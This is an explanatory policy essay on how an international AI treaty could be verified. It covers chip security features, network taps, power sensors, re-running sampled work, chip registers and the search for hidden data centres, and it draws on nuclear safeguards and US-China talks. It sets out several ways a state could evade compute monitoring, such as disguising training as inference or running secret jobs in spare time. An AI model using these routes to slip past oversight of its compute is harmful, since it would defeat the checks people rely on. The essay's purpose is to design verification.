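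A more thorough method would be for inspectors to image the circuits of a few randomly chosen chips, which destroys them, and check the images against the design files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this comparison among the unsolved research problems. The owner would also have to hand over the design, or at least let a trusted computer compare it with the images and report only whether they match. Information barriers for plutonium work the same way, and here too each side would have to trust the computer.

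Petrie and colleagues recommend building the guarantee processor from published security designs, which experts in any country can examine. The maker could then keep the AI chip secret, provided that everything entering and leaving it had to pass through this processor. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory had built the published design and that the AI chip had no other way to communicate, but that would be much less work than understanding the whole chip.

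Countries have found it difficult to share protective technology even when both sides wanted to. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because explaining it could expose sensitive information about their own systems.

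China has shown how a state may react to a rival's chip. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed mandatory location tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a way to track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that it did and argued publicly that such functions would make chips less secure for everyone. Nvidia later embraced location software, which probably did not reassure Beijing, even though the software is a separate tool and not a hidden function of the H20.

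If China came to rely on its own chips, the problem would be reversed, and American inspectors would have to decide whether to believe records from processors that China had designed and made. This could happen before the more ambitious mechanisms are ready. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2026, they would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the United States and its allies lose control of advanced chip manufacturing by about 2032, and with it the power to insist on such mechanisms.

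Baker and colleagues consider untrusted suppliers one of the most serious obstacles to verification built into chips, and note that states might have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough. They therefore also propose separate monitoring devices that both sides would vet and attach to the chips a data centre already has.

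## Checking how declared data centres are used and finding undeclared ones

The monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues propose are part of a broader scheme for verifying an agreement between rival states. Each state would declare its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- the declared computing took place as described;
- it complied with the agreed rules;
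- the declared chips did no other large job;
- the state has no large group of chips that it left off its list.

Baker's team adapted this list from a framework the IAEA uses. A state that wants to cheat will pick whichever of the four options inspectors check least well, so strong checks on the first three achieve little if the state can hide a data centre.

### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each layer, in its full form, could cover all four points by itself, so inspectors could still check all four if one or two layers failed. The table summarises the layers as they stood in 2025.

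| Layer | Evidence | Cost in secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed certificates of the code and data behind a model or an output | Low for the AI developer if the features work, but the chipmaker may have to disclose its design | Limited versions exist, but attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | A random sample of the data that chips exchange | Potentially high, because a tap reads the traffic and needs it decrypted | Tapping every link would require redesigned hardware |
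| Sensors outside the chips, plus repeats of sampled work | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals, compared with the declared work | Low for the sensors, but repeating work requires the model, data and code | Simple sensors, but unfinished methods of analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Staff might reveal more than violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Staff's answers, and contradictions between them | Similar, though both sides can agree on the topics | Could start soon |
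| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacked computers | The target cannot limit what spies collect | Already in use |

Secrecy is a bigger problem here than at a reactor, because anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model, while an inspector who examines fuel assemblies doesn't gain a reactor. Baker's team therefore suggests a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the machines. The inspected state controls the space around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. The model, data and code go in, and only a short result comes out, such as pass or fail. Information barriers for plutonium follow the same principle. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but these were cooperating partners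 with no reason to deceive one another.

On-chip features could provide the most precise evidence, because they record the computing directly instead of inferring it from outside, but their security record is discouraging. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and a competitor's comparable technologies. Makers can repair some flaws with new firmware, but flaws in the silicon can be removed only by replacing the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

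The methods that rely on people need no new technology, and training a leading model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A government might still confine a violation to a few carefully chosen, closely watched staff, and the number it needs may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker's team considers the reliability of these methods unclear, but notes that they also protect the technical methods, because anyone who tampers with a chip or alters its design might talk.

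### The draft treaty of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with much stricter rules. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

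The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would cover even models that are no longer at the frontier, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train according to the estimates Scher and colleagues use.

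States would register their AI chips and move them into declared facilities. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the declared facilities and would monitor their power use, heat and network traffic. If inspectors could not confirm by these methods that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

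This fallback shares the main advantage of monitoring Russia's closed reactors, which is that any sustained activity is a violation. But stored chips, unlike a long-closed reactor, could be running again the same day. At the speed assumed for export controls, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that this leaves too little breakout time. If the chips were destroyed and the factories that make them dismantled, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to preserve existing uses of AI, and are optimistic that good verification and a firm political response would be enough. North Korea gives some reason to doubt the political response, since inspectors reported its breach at once and it still kept the plutonium.

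### The same chips and no residue

AI chips mostly multiply large tables of numbers, whether they are training a model or running one (inference). During inference, the chips pass data forward through the model to produce each piece of text. During training, they also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, then share these changes with each other and apply them.

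An outside observer can often tell whether chips are training a model or answering users' questions (inference). During training, chips usually work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, and they exchange a lot of data. Inference is busier at some times of day than others, and separate groups of chips need to exchange little data. Power readings alone may be enough to tell which is happening. Baker and colleagues regard this distinction as useful but too coarse to verify most rules, because it does not identify the model or the data.

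Newer training methods have also blurred the distinction between training and inference. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and software grades its answers, then adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Much of the computing goes into generating the answers, which is inference. A developer could therefore pass off part of a training run as serving customers.

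Once the work has finished, inspectors would find it harder to establish how a data centre was used than how a reactor was run. At Yongbyon, the isotopes in the plutonium, waste and graphite held evidence of the reactor's past operation. A chip used for forbidden training last month is, for practical purposes, identical to one used for weather forecasting. The only product is data, which the owner can delete or move. Inspectors therefore have to record the work as it happens, much as they count fuel bundles leaving a CANDU reactor, because no later measurement can fill a gap in the record.

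### Repeating samples of the work

Inspectors can substitute for a physical trace by repeating part of the declared work, as in Yonadav Shavit's proposal for signed records. Baker's team points out that this can work even if nobody trusts the inspected chips, because the operator can save copies of the model at intervals and inspectors can rerun randomly chosen intervals on a trusted cluster.

Inspectors don't need to repeat many of the declared intervals. If 5 percent were false, repeating 45 chosen at random would give a 90 percent chance of catching at least one false interval. The IAEA aims for that probability where it wants a high level of detection. If 1 percent were false, inspectors would need to repeat about 230 for the same chance.

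But repeating a computation doesn't always give the same result, even when the operator is honest. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary with how many requests a server is handling. In September 2025 the American company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. It then rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers were identical, though the software ran more slowly.

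Another approach is to tolerate small differences. The operator stores a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, and a verifier recomputes it and checks that the two closely match. Prime Intellect, the company that led the INTELLECT-1 project, published a test of this method in early 2025. In the company's tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, and checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

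These results are encouraging for inference, but both tests were far easier than verifying a treaty, because neither involved a government that controlled the data centre and had months to prepare a deception. A developer might design data and code so that a training run that never happened appears to reproduce correctly, and Baker's team lists detecting such fakes as an open problem. The verifier may also need the same type of chip as the operator, and that chip could contain a hidden flaw. Imitating the chip in software instead would be about 10,000 times slower, according to one of the 18 experts the team interviewed.

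### Measuring from outside the chip

Repeating declared jobs cannot reveal a job that the operator never declared. To detect undeclared jobs, inspectors need to know how much computing the chips did in total, which they could estimate from power use. If the declared jobs account for only part of the total, inspectors need an explanation for the rest. They could also check whether the declared jobs ran more slowly than they should have, since the operator might have fitted other work in between.

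Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s spent 30 days on an approved job that needed only 27. In the three spare days, the chips could perform about 10²⁴ operations, enough for a whole training run at the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors would struggle to notice that the job ran 10 percent slower than necessary, because the efficiency of honest training runs varies by more than that. Working out how fast a given job should run is another open problem.

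Network taps would provide a separate check. A secret training run on hundreds of chips requires the chips to exchange data, and inspectors could compare a sample of the traffic with what the declared work should produce. Taps reveal less the further they are from the chips, so the most useful links to tap are those between neighbouring chips. However, the hardware for these links is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip.

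Baker and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no research. They found $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for tamper-resistant enclosures and related devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million from a programme announced in 2025. They thought an operator could probably evade the technical layers until there is substantial progress on these problems.

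### How many chips would have to go missing

A rough calculation shows how small a loss inspectors would have to detect. An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the speed used earlier for export controls, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A training run at the draft treaty's limit therefore takes

10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days.

Suppose the agreement covers 1 million H100s, and inspectors choose chips at random from the register and ask to see them. The table shows how many chips a state would have to remove for one secret run, and how many the inspectors would have to check for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

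| Length of the secret run | Missing H100s | Share of 1 million | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 960 | 0.1 percent | 2,400 |
| Three months | 320 | 0.03 percent | 7,200 |
| One year | 80 | 0.008 percent | 28,000 |

The real shares would be smaller, since analysts expected Nvidia to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024 alone.

The IAEA's 8 kg goal for plutonium is usually a larger share of the total. It is about 4 percent of what a reactor like Bushehr makes in a year. The Office of Technology Assessment thought accountancy became unreliable at reprocessing plants that handle more than roughly 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. A plant of that size separates about a tonne of plutonium a year, so 8 kg is slightly less than 1 percent of its annual output. A secret one-month training run would take a share of the chips about one-eighth as large.

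However, chips are still no harder to count than plutonium at such a plant, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, like fuel assemblies. Counting them avoids the measurement errors that affect plutonium in pipes. An inspectorate could easily carry out a few thousand checks, but the results would be reliable only if the register was complete to begin with and owners couldn't show the same chip twice.

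The use of the chips is much harder to account for, because inspectors have to estimate it from imperfect measurements. If they could explain 99 percent of everything 1 million H100s did in a year, the remaining 1 percent would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 100 times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Baker's team designed its layers to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit, and the team accepts that smaller violations could go undetected within the margin of error. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ would therefore have to rely heavily on knowing where the chips are and keeping many of them switched off.

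### Finding undeclared data centres

Chips emit no radiation, which rules out environmental sampling, one of the IAEA's best tools. Inspectors found uranium particles at Dair Alzour after Syria had cleared the site, but a room that once held chips would contain nothing comparable. Some sceptics conclude that inspectors would have nothing to detect, but radiation matters less for finding secret sites in the first place. It did not lead anyone to the reactor at Dair Alzour, which had never run, and it gives little help from a distance in finding enrichment plants. Governments found such places through intelligence, purchases and satellite images, all of which could also help find data centres.

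Large data centres are hard to conceal. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 MW, several times the heat output of the old Yongbyon reactor. They also need a substation and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph both, and the heat from the cooling equipment shows up in infrared images. But 960 chips need only about 1.3 MW, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes, and could fit into a factory that already uses more than that. Inspectors would probably not be able to detect them from electricity records and satellite images.

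A state could also build a data centre underground or underwater. Baker and colleagues argue that unusual construction creates other evidence, because few companies know how to build a data centre underwater and their staff could report it. A state could also hide rooms inside a declared data centre. To find them, they suggest inspecting the building during construction, borrowing the IAEA's design information verification. Inspectors could also compare the power supply and cooling with the declared number of chips, as nuclear inspectors compare a reactor's cooling with its declared power.

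Supply-chain records are more promising for small sites, because they track chips instead of buildings. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most leading AI chips, so inspectors could start counting chips at its factories and follow a random sample until their owners destroy them. This would work even if a developer spread a training run over many locations. Suppliers of other specialised equipment could provide a second set of records, and auditors could check whether a company's spending matched the chips it declared.

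The millions of chips already sold are the weak point. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies search for them using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites). They argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total, so the old stock would matter even if new production soon dwarfed it. By the calculation above, 960 missing chips are enough to complete a prohibited run in a month. They also reject a purely voluntary register, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

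Counting chips from the factory also depends on access to every factory. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors will have to count at Chinese factories too, and China could make chips there without reporting them, as Syria did with reactor fuel it declared only in 2026.

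### An IAEA for AI?

OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, supported a similar idea the following month. The IAEA has useful experience in keeping registers, sealing equipment, sampling and protecting commercial secrets. It verifies compliance but leaves punishment to governments. A neutral inspectorate may get access that a rival government would not, as the IAEA did at Yongbyon in 1992.

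Critics say such an organisation would take too long to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its board approved the model for comprehensive safeguards only in 1971 and the Additional Protocol only in 1997. Supporters of AI verification reply that two countries can move faster than a worldwide organisation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 and began inspecting each other's sites the following July. Baker's team thinks governments could start with interviews and whistleblower programmes while engineers develop the devices, and Scher and colleagues propose introducing their treaty in stages. But missiles are much easier to verify than computing, and testimony alone may not satisfy governments that fear losing an AI race.

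The IAEA has also never had to inspect the strongest powers against their will. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China above all. The draft treaty therefore gives those two countries control of its governing council and supports their own efforts to check on each other. This might win their consent, but it would make the system less neutral, and neutrality was one of the main reasons for copying the IAEA.

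A further objection is that AI models can be copied. A state that diverts 8 kg of plutonium has enough for about one weapon, but a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes and can be copied onto any portable drive large enough to hold it. If inspectors discover a secret training run after it has finished, they may never find every copy. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, an agreement would also have to control inference, which would require more intrusive inspections. Baker's team suggests that network taps or secure chips might keep a declared model's parameters encrypted so that only monitored chips could run it. This could limit theft from a cooperative developer, but it wouldn't restrict the use of a model trained in secret.

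The hardest objection to answer is that AI methods improve quickly. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After two years at that rate, about 110 H100s could do in a month what takes 960 today. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, would need about five years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations today, but about seven months to train an equally capable one after two years of progress.

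Scher and colleagues would ban the research that produces these improvements and verify the ban through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Nuclear safeguards offer little precedent for such a ban, because the Additional Protocol requires states to report research on the fuel cycle but does not prohibit it. Baker and colleagues instead accept that no agreement can hold back a given level of AI ability forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before others can build equivalent systems. This aim is more modest and much easier to verify, but it helps only if defences are possible. Scher and colleagues doubt that they are for some threats, such as biological weapons.

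### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to discuss AI risks and, in a few cases, have agreed on principles. The United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in August 2025, but neither has inspectors. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, relies on each country's own oversight and on reports to the other members.

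The most important talks are between the United States and China. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American and Chinese statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe almost identical commitments, although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Their passages on AI do not mention inspections, declarations of data centres or limits on training.

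On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such exchanges could help the two countries agree on what a future treaty should measure, but would not let either check the other's claims.

Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

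Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xi's reported remarks were more general, calling for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

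VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military AI does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding would be very difficult to verify in any case, because a commander can approve a machine's recommendation without considering it, and outsiders could not tell the difference from the outcome.

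Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, which seems to rule out an international inspectorate for now. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were the main unresolved issue.
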